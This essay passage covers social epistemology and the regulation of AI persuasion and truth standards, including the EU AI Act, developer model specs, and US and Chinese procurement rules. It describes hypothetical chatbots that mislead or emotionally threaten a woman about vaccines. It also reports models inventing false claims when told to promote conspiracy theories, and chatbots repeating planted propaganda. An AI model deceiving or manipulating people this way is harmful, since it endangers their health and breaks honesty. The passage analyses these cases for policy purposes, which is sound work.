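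Evidence may therefore favour truth among the claims that get a hearing, but power determines which claims get one. In this example, money is unrelated to which treatments work, so it weakens truth's advantage without reversing it. The result is worse if the missing evidence would all have supported the same conclusion. If a company studies its drug's benefits for years but never checks for liver damage, doctors may become more confident in the drug as they read more of the research.

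Outsiders can't always fix this by arguing. William Lynch (2022), in *Does Post-truth Expand or Restrict Political Choice*, says that critics of established science usually need something like their own laboratory. The writer Gary Taubes, who thinks low-carbohydrate diets are healthier than low-fat ones, had to raise money for a research institute to test the idea, and Lynch considers even that effort only partly successful.

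### Longino's four conditions

The American philosopher Helen Longino argues that social organisation can make inquiry more objective. She points out that evidence supports a claim only with the help of background assumptions. For example, anthropologists who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution took early stone tools as evidence of hunting. Others, who thought gathering by women mattered more, took similar stones as tools for digging up and preparing plants. People seldom notice an assumption that everyone around them shares, so they need critics who don't share it.

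Longino therefore treats objectivity as a matter of degree, and as something that belongs mainly to communities. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) and *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002), she sets out four conditions:

1. Venues for criticism. Journals, conferences and other forums must publish criticism of methods, evidence and assumptions, and give it much the same weight as original research.
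2. Uptake of criticism. The community must do more than tolerate its critics. Its beliefs must change over time in response to what they say.
3. Shared public standards. Critics must be able to appeal to standards that the community recognises, though people can criticise these too.
4. Tempered equality of authority. Nobody's view should prevail because of wealth or political power, and nobody's should lose because of sex or race. The equality is "tempered" because people can still differ in knowledge and ability.

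A community that met these conditions would be less likely to overlook someone like Tom Robinson or Carmita Wood. The conditions also partly answer the relativist's argument from circularity, because a community can expose each assumption to people who reject it, even though it can't step outside all its assumptions.

AIDS activists and researchers in the United States, for example, both listened to criticism and changed their minds. The activists complained that the researchers' rules for testing drugs were too strict, and the researchers changed some of them. According to William Lynch, the activists then moved away from their own position when the looser trials failed to find effective treatments quickly enough.

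### Critics in bad faith

Longino's conditions can also help people who want to delay a conclusion. The tobacco industry paid for real research to prolong a dispute, and it could have asked for venues, uptake and equal authority. William Lynch writes of "scientist-trolls" who exploit the norms of science for strategic ends. If the community must answer every objection, someone can waste its time by repeating ones it has already answered.

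One solution would be to exclude people who don't care whether what they say is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called such talk "bullshit", and Holman argues that any acceptable theory of knowledge must be able to identify it. But it is hard to identify from a speaker's motives. Holman reread the Republican memo on global warming that had alarmed Latour. Frank Luntz, who wrote it, presented his party as having the facts but losing to opponents who appealed to resentment and fear. Each side accused the other of misleading the public.

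Holman proposes Longino's account as a better way to judge dissent. Her conditions let one look at critics' conduct and ignore their motives. Critics, like the people they criticise, have to appeal to shared standards and respond to answers. A critic who keeps repeating a refuted point has less claim on everyone's attention, even if he is sincere.

The majority usually decides when an objection has been met, and it can be wrong. In the 1920s many geologists thought they had refuted Alfred Wegener's theory that continents move. They had good objections to the forces he proposed, but the continents do move, and most geologists accepted this only in the 1960s.

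A company can also pay to have its side represented among the critics. Holman applies Longino's account to flibanserin, a drug for low sexual desire in women. The FDA rejected it in 2010 and 2013. Then Even the Score, a campaign partly funded by the drug's manufacturer, accused the agency of neglecting women's sexual problems, and patients told the agency about their experiences. The FDA approved the drug in 2015. In trials, women who took it had about 0.5 to 1 more satisfying sexual events a month than those who took a placebo.

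Many of these patients were surely sincere, and medical researchers had neglected women. But the company's money influenced which patients the FDA heard from. This conflicts with Longino's fourth condition, under which wealth shouldn't buy authority. The condition would be hard to enforce, though, without also silencing patients who can't afford to campaign for themselves.

### Honest communities that get it wrong

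A community can come close to meeting all four conditions and still be wrong. By the 1990s, observational studies suggested that women who took hormones after menopause had a third to a half less heart disease. Critics objected that these women tended to be healthier and richer anyway. Journals published the objection and researchers tried to adjust for it, but many doctors kept prescribing hormones partly to protect the heart.

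The Women's Health Initiative tested this by randomly assigning 16,608 women to hormones or a placebo. It stopped the trial in 2002 because the harms outweighed the benefits. Of the 8,506 women who took hormones, 164 had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, compared with 122 of the 8,102 who took the placebo. The trial did not support the claim that hormones protect against heart disease, though later analyses suggest that the effect depends on the age at which women start treatment.

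Medicine had fallen short of Longino's conditions, as a defender of hers could point out, because one manufacturer had paid ghostwriters to produce favourable articles. But if every error counts as proof that a community broke a condition, nobody could ever show that the conditions fail. In the same way, Aristotle could blame any defeat of the truth on its speakers.

More plausibly, the conditions make errors easier to find and correct, but they can't produce evidence that nobody has gathered. The US government's health research agency launched the Women's Health Initiative in 1991, after members of Congress complained that researchers were neglecting women. This political pressure led the government to fund the research that settled the specialists' debate.

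Longino's conditions would not help a community that debated openly but never tested its claims. People who consult a poison oracle could hold conferences, answer their critics and treat one another as equals, and still learn nothing from the oracle. Longino is an empiricist, so she also expects communities to test their claims against experience.

### Does post-truth extend the symmetry principle?

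In 2016 Oxford Dictionaries chose "post-truth" as its word of the year, defining it as describing circumstances in which objective facts influence public opinion less than appeals to emotion and personal belief. The choice started a dispute in science and technology studies, a field that grew partly out of Bloor's symmetry principle, which holds that true and false beliefs should be explained in the same way.

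The sociologist Steve Fuller claims that post-truth politics extends this principle from scientists to the public. In his view, "all perspectives are in principle equal", and which one prevails depends on who controls the rules of the game. People can describe the same agreement among experts as consensus or as groupthink. Fuller compares the scientific establishment to a medieval Pope. In a 2018 book quoted in *Post-Truth Imaginations* (Rommetveit, 2022), he calls post-truth a triumph of democracy over elitism, but admits that it may bring more chaos.

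Fuller's best argument is historical. Ernst Mach's criticism of Newtonian physics helped inspire Einstein, even though Max Planck, a leading physicist of the time, attacked Mach. So people should be slow to assume that a defeated view is false.

Fuller also says that any dominant perspective must at some point prove itself against competitors or give up its position. If proving itself means passing tests, perspectives won't stay equal for long, because some will do better than others. If it only means winning people over, a drug salesman could prove himself with frightening stories.

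In *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, Michael Lynch (2017; not the William Lynch who also argues with Fuller) replies that Fuller has misunderstood symmetry. A sociologist who explains why people accept a fact can still accept it herself, as long as her explanation doesn't rely on its being true. Michael Lynch also thinks it is hubris to suppose that his small field caused post-truth politics. Many of the disputes were about ordinary facts, such as the size of the crowd at Donald Trump's inauguration, which people can lie about without drawing on sociology.

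He is right about what the principle says, but its effects are a separate question. In 1990 Pam Scott, Evelleen Richards and Brian Martin argued that a symmetrical account of a scientific controversy nearly always helps the side with less scientific credibility. Söderberg agrees that such an account strengthens the weakest actor. In *STS as science or politics?* (2017), Collins, Evans and Weinel agree with Fuller that the logic of symmetry invites scepticism about experts, though they regret this and he does not.

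William Lynch objects for a different reason, arguing that post-truth doesn't give the public more power. He describes populism as a strategy one elite uses against another. He also argues that a few large companies have already written the rules of online debate into their software, and keep the details secret as intellectual property. Yet he doubts that removing false claims from social media works, because people who suspect a conspiracy may take the removal as proof of it.

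Fuller (2022), in *Symmetry in World-Historic Perspective*, rejects William Lynch's comparison of post-truth populism with fascism and defends the ideal that anyone could be the judge of anyone else. He doesn't answer the point about software, which matters because being allowed to speak doesn't guarantee an audience. Someone with ten minutes to read about a drug will mostly see whatever the software puts first. If it ranks posts by how many people share them, there is no particular reason for a true report to appear near the top.

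William Lynch would rather support promising minority views within science. His example is Modern Monetary Theory. According to this theory, a government that issues its own currency needn't balance its budget as a household does, and can spend until the economy runs short of real capacity. Many economists reject the theory, and Lynch thinks their consensus has closed off political choices. But Fuller could reasonably ask why Lynch should be the one to decide which minority views are promising.

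## Rules on how AI systems may persuade

In an invented example, a town of 100,000 people has vaccinated 90,000 against a virus. Over the winter, the virus kills 18 vaccinated people and 10 unvaccinated ones. A chatbot tells a 70-year-old woman that 64% of those who died had been vaccinated, and she decides not to have the vaccine. The figure is correct, but the death rate was 2 in 10,000 among the vaccinated and 10 in 10,000 among the unvaccinated. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the vaccine cut the risk of death by four-fifths.

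A second chatbot tells her about a nonexistent trial in which the vaccine doubled the number of heart attacks. A third works out from her messages that she is lonely, and threatens to stop talking to her if she gets the vaccine.

A rule against the first chatbot would have to cover the accuracy of the overall impression it gives. A rule against the second would cover the accuracy of each statement, and a rule against the third would cover its technique.

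| What the rule covers | What an enforcer needs to know | Does it require a ruling on the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | What the system did, and sometimes how it affects people | Usually not |
| Each statement | Whether the factual claims are true | Only if the system states its conclusion as a fact |
| Overall impression | What people came away believing, and what the full evidence supports | Often |

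A regulator can usually spot a bad technique by reading the conversation and the system's instructions. For example, a threat to end a friendship is no reason to think a vaccine is dangerous, so the regulator can object to the threat without knowing whether the vaccine is safe. Appeals to fear are harder to judge, because a frightening warning is manipulative only if it is out of proportion to the danger, so the regulator has to know how big the danger is.

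Someone can check the heart-attack trial by searching journals and trial registers, without deciding whether the vaccine is safe. A chatbot's outright claim that the vaccine does more harm than good is harder to handle, because the conclusion is itself one of the statements to be checked. A narrower rule that forbids only invented sources, quotations and data could avoid this problem.

Checking what impression a figure gives people takes something like an experiment. Researchers could show one group the 64% figure and another group the two death rates, then ask both how much the vaccine lowers the risk. If the first group thinks the vaccine makes no difference, the figure is misleading. But somebody has to decide that the death rates are the right comparison, and in this case that comes close to deciding whether the vaccine works.

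A rule that covers only false statements may miss most of the damage. In 2024 Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how vaccine stories on Facebook in early 2021 had affected Americans' willingness to be vaccinated. Stories that fact-checkers hadn't flagged, many of them accurate but misleading, reduced that willingness about 46 times as much as flagged misinformation did, mainly because far more people saw them. One of the most viewed was a newspaper story whose headline accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. The estimate is rough because it combines survey experiments with view counts, and it covers news stories, not chatbots.

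### What EU law prohibits

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on AI, bans some manipulation in Article 5(1)(a). The ban has applied since February 2025, and authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It covers companies that supply an AI system and organisations that use one, but not people who use one for purely personal purposes. An AI system breaks the rule only if it meets all of these conditions:

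1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. It materially distorts people's behaviour, or has that as its objective.
3. It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

**Technique.** The Act doesn't define subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The original proposal covered only subliminal ones, and FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament added the other two by amendment. In guidelines approved in February 2025, the European Commission describes manipulative techniques as ones that aim to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or personal weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information.

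The rules can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because a system can learn it from its training. A chatbot that makes things up by accident may be exempt if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it is neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas such as health or elections.

**Distorted behaviour.** The ban concerns what people do, so a chatbot that convinced a million people that the Moon landings were fake would probably fall outside it, unless they acted on the belief in some harmful way. Regulators have to prove only that the technique is likely to change people's behaviour, not that it already has. They normally consider its effect on an average member of the group it reaches, but can look at particular individuals if the system tailors its messages to them.

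**Impaired decision.** To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options and the risks and benefits of each. The Commission borrows from EU consumer law the principle that accurate information can mislead people if it is presented in a distorting way. Lawful persuasion, by contrast, is described by the Commission as giving relevant and accurate information and being open about the system's aims, though it may appeal to emotion as well as reason.

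The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. This is a poor test, because a trade union's chatbot would not be manipulating an employer if it gave him excellent evidence for a pay rise, even though the rise would cost him money.

**Significant harm.** The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Commission considers it lawful, for example, for a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because some temporary discomfort isn't significant harm. To reach that verdict, a regulator has to accept that smoking is bad for people. So regulators often have to judge the conclusion a system promotes in order to apply the harm condition,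 which they don't have to do for the condition about technique.

### Applying the ban to the vaccine chatbots

The chatbot that invented a trial meets the first condition if its aim or effect is to deceive. Its provider could call the trial an accidental error. That excuse is weak if it offers the chatbot for health advice, but stronger for a general chatbot that gets a health question. The woman changed her behaviour by refusing the vaccine, and she couldn't make an informed decision because she was badly wrong about the risks.

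Harm is harder to establish. Refusing the vaccine raises her risk of dying that winter from 2 to 10 in 10,000. An extra risk of 8 in 10,000 may not make her death "reasonably likely". But if the chatbot persuades 100,000 people like her, about 80 more of them will die. The ban covers harm to groups, so the case against a chatbot with a large audience is much stronger.

The chatbot that quoted the 64% figure could break the same rule, since misleading information counts as deceptive and the effect on her was the same. This would be harder to prove, because the provider could say that the chatbot correctly answered her question, and a regulator would need an experiment or similar evidence to show that the answer misleads people. The Commission also says that regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high.

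Suppose the chatbot instead uses a true but misleading claim to promote the vaccine. It says nobody in a trial of 200 people had a serious reaction, when it knows the reaction affects one person in 50,000. If the vaccine is as good as it looks, people are unlikely to suffer significant harm from it, so the ban probably doesn't apply. This limit is reasonable in a law against harm, but it leaves a lot of manipulation lawful.

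A more precise rule might resemble one that the EU added to Article 5 in 2026, which prohibits AI systems that create realistic sexual images of people without their consent. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaks this rule if the system is intended to create such images, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification.

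The same test could apply to invented evidence. Three of the four advanced models that Costello and colleagues tested would probably have failed it, because they made many false claims when promoting conspiracy theories.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary July 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The others are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control.

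The code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. Unlike Article 5, this definition covers beliefs that nobody acts on. It lists persuasion as a means of distortion, along with deception and personalised targeting. The definition leaves unclear whether a model that used sound evidence to change the minds of millions of people would be distorting their beliefs.

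Before releasing a model, a signatory must describe how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the risk again. But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the code sets no limit on how persuasive or deceptive a model may be. EPD's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) criticises the wording as too abstract to act on and recommends naming concrete threats, such as personalised messages that discourage people from voting.

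The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It sent its first requests for information later that month, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some covered security, external testing and monitoring, and others covered copyright and training data.

In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. None of the reported questions was specifically about manipulation. Uuk also summarises an open letter arguing that the EU needs to be able to verify what companies say, because the most demanding obligations depend on companies' own declarations.

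### What developers forbid

Developers' own rules don't require significant harm, so they apply to many conversations that the EU ban doesn't reach. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. Claude also shouldn't say things it believes to be false, or create false impressions with selective emphasis or technically true statements. Giving the 64% figure without the death rates would break the rule against false impressions.

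These honesty rules apply only to sincere assertions, so Claude can still write a one-sided essay when asked. Anthropic tests its models partly by having another AI system hold simulated conversations with them and look for deception and other bad behaviour.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI said it would not allow anyone to use them for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the latest version, from October 2026, as resting on five values, including honesty and human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared this version with an earlier one and found the two similar in philosophy and in practice.

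The new version of OpenAI's Spec keeps objectivity as the default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) notes that the model shouldn't assume someone wants one merely because she would probably like to hear it. This usefully distinguishes requested advocacy from flattery. OpenAI has published prompts for testing whether its models follow the Spec. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

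OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for, and in 2023 the list included persuasion. To test for it, the company compared GPT-4o's political articles and conversations with human ones, and later models' arguments with human replies on r/ChangeMyView. In April 2025 OpenAI took persuasion off the list and said it would deal with the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These measures govern how people use a model and how it behaves, but they don't test how persuasive it could be if someone got round them.

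Google DeepMind did the opposite that September and added harmful manipulation to its own framework. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably lead to severe, large-scale harm. If a model reaches it, the company must consider further safeguards. The threshold doesn't determine what a model may say in ordinary conversation.

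Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested for this kind of manipulation by measuring both how often a model used manipulative cues and how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The first measure didn't reliably predict the second, so a developer that counts only cues could misjudge how dangerous a model is.

Models don't always follow these documents. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after the constitution, which says that businesses using Claude may not turn it against their users. Yet when Costello and colleagues told the model to promote conspiracy theories to people who hadn't asked for a one-sided case, and allowed it to invent evidence, about 41% of its claims were false.

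### Which rules the evidence supports

The best direct evidence is for a truth constraint, which more than halved GPT-4o's success in promoting conspiracy theories but only slightly reduced its success in debunking them. However, it would not stop a model from quoting the 64% figure.

Regulators could check compliance by sampling a model's claims. If fact-checkers find that 12 of 200 randomly chosen claims are false, the model's overall rate of false claims is probably between about 3% and 10%. The sample should come from real conversations, because a company could otherwise submit its best examples. Those conversations should be used only with users' permission or with their identities removed.

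Refusing to argue for falsehoods can be even more effective. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theories it was supposed to promote, and belief in them fell. But to refuse, a model must decide which conclusions are false before the argument starts. The automated fact-check in that experiment classed about 2% of the theories as true, so a model that refused to argue for any of them would have been wrong about those. A popular model would repeat the same mistake with everyone who asked, and none of them would hear its best case for a true claim. A model that gives the best evidence on both sides and then its own assessment would do less damage when it is wrong.

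Measuring persuasion before release is useful only if the test measures it separately for true and false conclusions. Suppose one model raises belief in true claims by 12 points and in false claims by 4, while another raises both by 8. A limit on average persuasiveness would treat them alike, even though the first has a truth advantage of 8 points and the second has none. A better test would randomly assign the model true and false checkable conclusions to argue for, and report both results.

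Even a good test covers only the version the developer tested. Hackenburg and colleagues made models considerably more persuasive by giving them different instructions and further training, and other companies can do the same after a model's release.

In experiments by Jones and colleagues, timely feedback helped people judge an AI system but also made them more vulnerable to a model that had earned their trust and then misled them. A chatbot could give similar feedback by telling users when it finds that it misinformed them. This wouldn't help much on questions that nobody can settle soon.

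Since August 2026, the EU has required businesses to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, according to Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Transparency Rules*. This should make it harder for a chatbot to pose as someone's daughter, but it probably does little to make its arguments less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Most people believed the labels, but the messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups.

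An "AI" label doesn't show which conclusion the system is meant to argue for, or who chose it. A notice that a vaccine manufacturer, or a campaign against vaccines, had instructed the chatbot to persuade the listener could be more useful. A regulator could enforce such a notice without deciding whether the vaccine works. In the stick game that Barnett and colleagues ran, participants knew what each contestant wanted, and many of them discounted weak evidence accordingly. But the game was much simpler than a conversation about medicine, so it is still a guess whether a notice would protect people from a persuasive chatbot.

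### Free expression and one-sided advocacy

A government that can punish misleading arguments can also punish its critics. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about having received military medals. Four justices in the majority warned that if the government could punish such lies, there would be no clear limit on which other subjects it could police. Restricting an AI system can restrict its users, even though the system itself isn't a citizen, because people use AI to write what they want to say and to find out what others think.

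This objection is strongest against compulsory refusals and rules about impressions, because these may require an official to decide what people ought to conclude. It is much weaker against a ban on invented trials or on chatbots that impersonate relatives. Fraud and consumer law already punish some such deception, and the same four justices accepted that fraud laws are compatible with free speech. The First Amendment also restricts only governments, so OpenAI and Anthropic can set stricter rules for their own models.

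Even under a narrow law, a company that risks losing 7% of its turnover may make its chatbot avoid the subject of vaccines altogether. People would then hear less of the accurate evidence too, including reports of real side effects. Clear rules about what counts as an adequate safeguard would reduce this danger but not remove it.

The other objection is that one-sided advocacy is often legitimate. Defence lawyers, campaigners and student debaters all leave out evidence that hurts their case. A rule requiring every argument to leave a balanced impression would forbid much of what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic largely avoid this problem by letting users ask for a one-sided case. Someone who asks for one knows that it will leave out opposing evidence, just as a juror knows that a defence lawyer will.

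People who read AI-generated text may not know that an AI wrote it. A campaigner could ask a chatbot for 500 letters, each using only the evidence most likely to sway a particular voter. The EU requires a label on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, with exceptions, including for text that a human has reviewed. Rules for the chatbot therefore need to be combined with rules for the sender, such as a duty to say who paid for the letters. The case for restricting the chatbot is stronger when it tailors letters to individuals, because no opponent will see them all and be able to reply.

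AI safety researchers also need models that will argue for false conclusions. They can't measure a truth advantage without them, and debates between AI systems usually assign one side the wrong answer. Developers could allow this where the judge or participant knows that the model may be arguing for an assigned side, but forbid it in ordinary conversations, where the user has no reason to expect it.

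## Who decides what an AI system treats as true

An LLM told to use only accurate claims has to apply whatever standard of accuracy it picked up in training, so anyone who can change that standard can change what millions of people hear.

### How a standard gets into a model

Developers begin by training an LLM to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly human writing from the web. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on developing and governing AI that doesn't lie, points out that this teaches a model to imitate what people would write, which makes it only somewhat truthful. If 70% of the web pages that discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis wrongly said that it does, a model that imitated them perfectly would also say so 70% of the time.

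*TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models on 817 questions in 38 categories, many of them about popular misconceptions. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse. These models are long out of date, but the result helps explain why developers don't rely on text prediction alone.

The next step is to have people rate a model's answers. OpenAI did this in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Long Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and rank the model's answers. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and the researchers then trained the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly. They asked the contractors for answers that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, contractors were to put helpfulness first during training,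 but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

*Truth machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2024) argues that InstructGPT combined different, often conflicting ideas of truth from its data, design and human feedback into confident statements. That seems right, because web text favours what people often say, ratings favour what a contractor finds convincing, and the user can't tell which produced an answer. Still, the ratings helped. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to the TruthfulQA questions about twice as often as GPT-3.

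Developers now also write rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, describes a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of the business using the model, then the user's. Under the Spec, models should be objective by default, but what a model treats as objective still depends on what it learned from the text and the ratings.

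Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so their answers depend on what they find. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before it answered a controversial question. xAI then changed Grok's instructions. Outsiders can try to influence answers by planting sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from a pro-Russian network of websites in a third of its tests. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues later found that chatbots repeated such claims in only about 5% of answers, mostly on subjects that reputable sites had hardly covered.

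### The American rules

In July 2025, President Trump issued an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US federal agencies to buy only LLMs that follow two principles (Federal Register, 2025).

The principle of truth-seeking mostly specifies a method. A model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of ideological neutrality also specifies a conclusion, because it forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order's opening section lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts in DEI.

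One of the order's complaints is clearly about accuracy, since an image model had changed the race or sex of Vikings and the Founding Fathers. But whether unconscious bias affects hiring is also partly a factual question. If good studies found that it does, a model that reported them would follow the first principle but might break the second.

The order still lets developers build in an ideological judgement if the user asks for it or can readily see it. They can meet the second condition by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. The order also says the government should hesitate to regulate models sold privately.

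The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies in December how to apply the order. It restates the principles without mentioning DEI. Agencies must ask sellers for documents about the model and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political subjects, and features that make a model cite its sources. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

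The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since moved further away from naming conclusions. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that the agency named DEI in its March 2026 draft clause but removed it in the June draft. The June draft also listed ways a slant could enter a model, including the choice of training data, later training, retrieved references and standing instructions.

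According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the final version of the policy mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the policy has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October 2026 and that formal rulemaking will follow.

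However, the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors of its own choosing, and may suspend a model at any time. Officials could therefore use the tests to bring back prescribed conclusions. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, and three other organisations had raised this worry about the June draft, arguing that undefined principles and government-chosen benchmarks could push developers to change their models to suit whichever administration was in power. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found that some earlier critics were relieved by the final text but still worried about how it would work in practice.

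The Pentagon has kept the original principles. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* quotes an official who calls compliance mandatory. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* that the wording is broad enough for officials to apply it unevenly.

### The Chinese rules

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China, whoever pays for them. Developers must take steps to make training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, and to make their models' output more accurate and reliable. An April 2023 draft went further by requiring generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee.

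The Measures are much more direct than the American order about which conclusions are acceptable. Services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power, undermines national unity or damages the country's image. A true statement can damage a country's image, so the last ban applies regardless of accuracy.

A technical document of February 2024 turned these duties into tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the February document, a developer keeps a list of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model has to refuse at least 95% of those tested. The developer also keeps a list of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. For some specialised services, such as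 medical information, the document treats content as inaccurate if it seriously contradicts scientific common knowledge or mainstream understanding. In 1985, a test of mainstream understanding would have counted against anyone who said that drugs for irregular heartbeats were killing patients.

| Rule | Methods it names | Conclusions it names | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2025 | Accuracy, scientific inquiry, stated uncertainty | DEI is a dogma | Federal purchases |
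| GSA clause, 2026 | Much the same, with "reasonable efforts" | None in the text, but officials choose the tests | GSA purchases |
| China's Interim Measures, 2023 | More accurate data and output | Core socialist values, national unity, the country's image | Public services |

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. This fits the Chinese rules, but the comparison is hardly neutral, because a rival government chose the narratives and didn't run a matching test for American ones.

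### A few suppliers of arguments

People who distrust both governments may not want companies to decide either. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) worries that a few companies will dominate the "marketplace of arguments", the supply of arguments people draw on when they discuss public questions. Ideally, this supply would include the main arguments on every side. People need time and effort to produce arguments, while an LLM can produce thousands in minutes. Only a handful of companies can afford to build leading models, and they could crowd out everyone else even if their models were no more persuasive than people, gave only sound reasons and were used with good intentions.

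Dominance matters even if the dominant source is as accurate as the sources it replaces. Suppose two independent encyclopedias each get 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong. When the first is wrong, there is a 95% chance that the second will contradict it. If both instead copy their answers from a single model with the same error rate, they will always agree. A reader is misled just as often as before, but can no longer discover errors by comparing the two.

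McKenna's argument is weaker if people can easily get models from elsewhere. Anyone with a suitable computer can now run models that developers have released for download, but most people use whatever chatbot is already on their phone.

### Locking in today's mistakes

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI researcher Beth Barnes (2021) warned that even careful efforts to make AI systems truthful could lock in "our existing biases and assumptions". Developers have to judge truthfulness by what people now believe. If people learn from the models and write what they learned, that text can become training data for the next models, and an error may start to look like a consensus.

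Facebook's handling of claims about COVID-19 shows how quickly a standard can go out of date. In February 2021 it began removing claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, as calls grew for a fuller investigation of whether the virus came from a laboratory, a question people still dispute. Facebook could drop its written rule in a day, but an assumption that a model has absorbed from millions of documents is harder to remove because the developer may not know it is there.

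Barnes still recommended training models to be factual, neutral and well calibrated, rather than to follow any particular set of values. When a model is well calibrated, the claims it rates as 90% likely turn out true about 90% of the time. She also advised against training models simply on customers' approval, since this teaches them to tell people what they want to hear. Calibration reduces the danger of lock-in, because a model that gives the accepted view a 90% chance of being true leaves its users a reason to look at new evidence.

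### AI as a regime of truth

*Artificial Truth* (2026) applies Foucault's idea of a regime of truth to AI and online platforms. It argues that LLMs produce "synthetic truth", which people accept because it is fluent, and that automated fact-checkers turn particular people's judgements into probabilities that look neutral. Under this regime, the paper argues, people judge claims more by whether they sound plausible to a machine and suit a platform than by whether they match reality.

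The point about fact-checkers is a good one, because a score of 0.87 looks like a measurement but depends on which examples somebody labelled false when building the system. The broader claim is harder to assess, because the article develops concepts and doesn't study any particular system. The claim also needs a distinction between what a regime accepts as true and what is true. TruthfulQA could not have shown that fluent models repeated falsehoods if there had been no other way to find out what was false.

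### What happens without a standard

A model would learn which claims people repeat and which answers raters like even if the company training it set no standard of truth. If the company told it to refuse contested questions, somebody would have to decide which questions were contested. If the model had to give every side equal space, a claim that 2% of researchers accept would take up half the answer.

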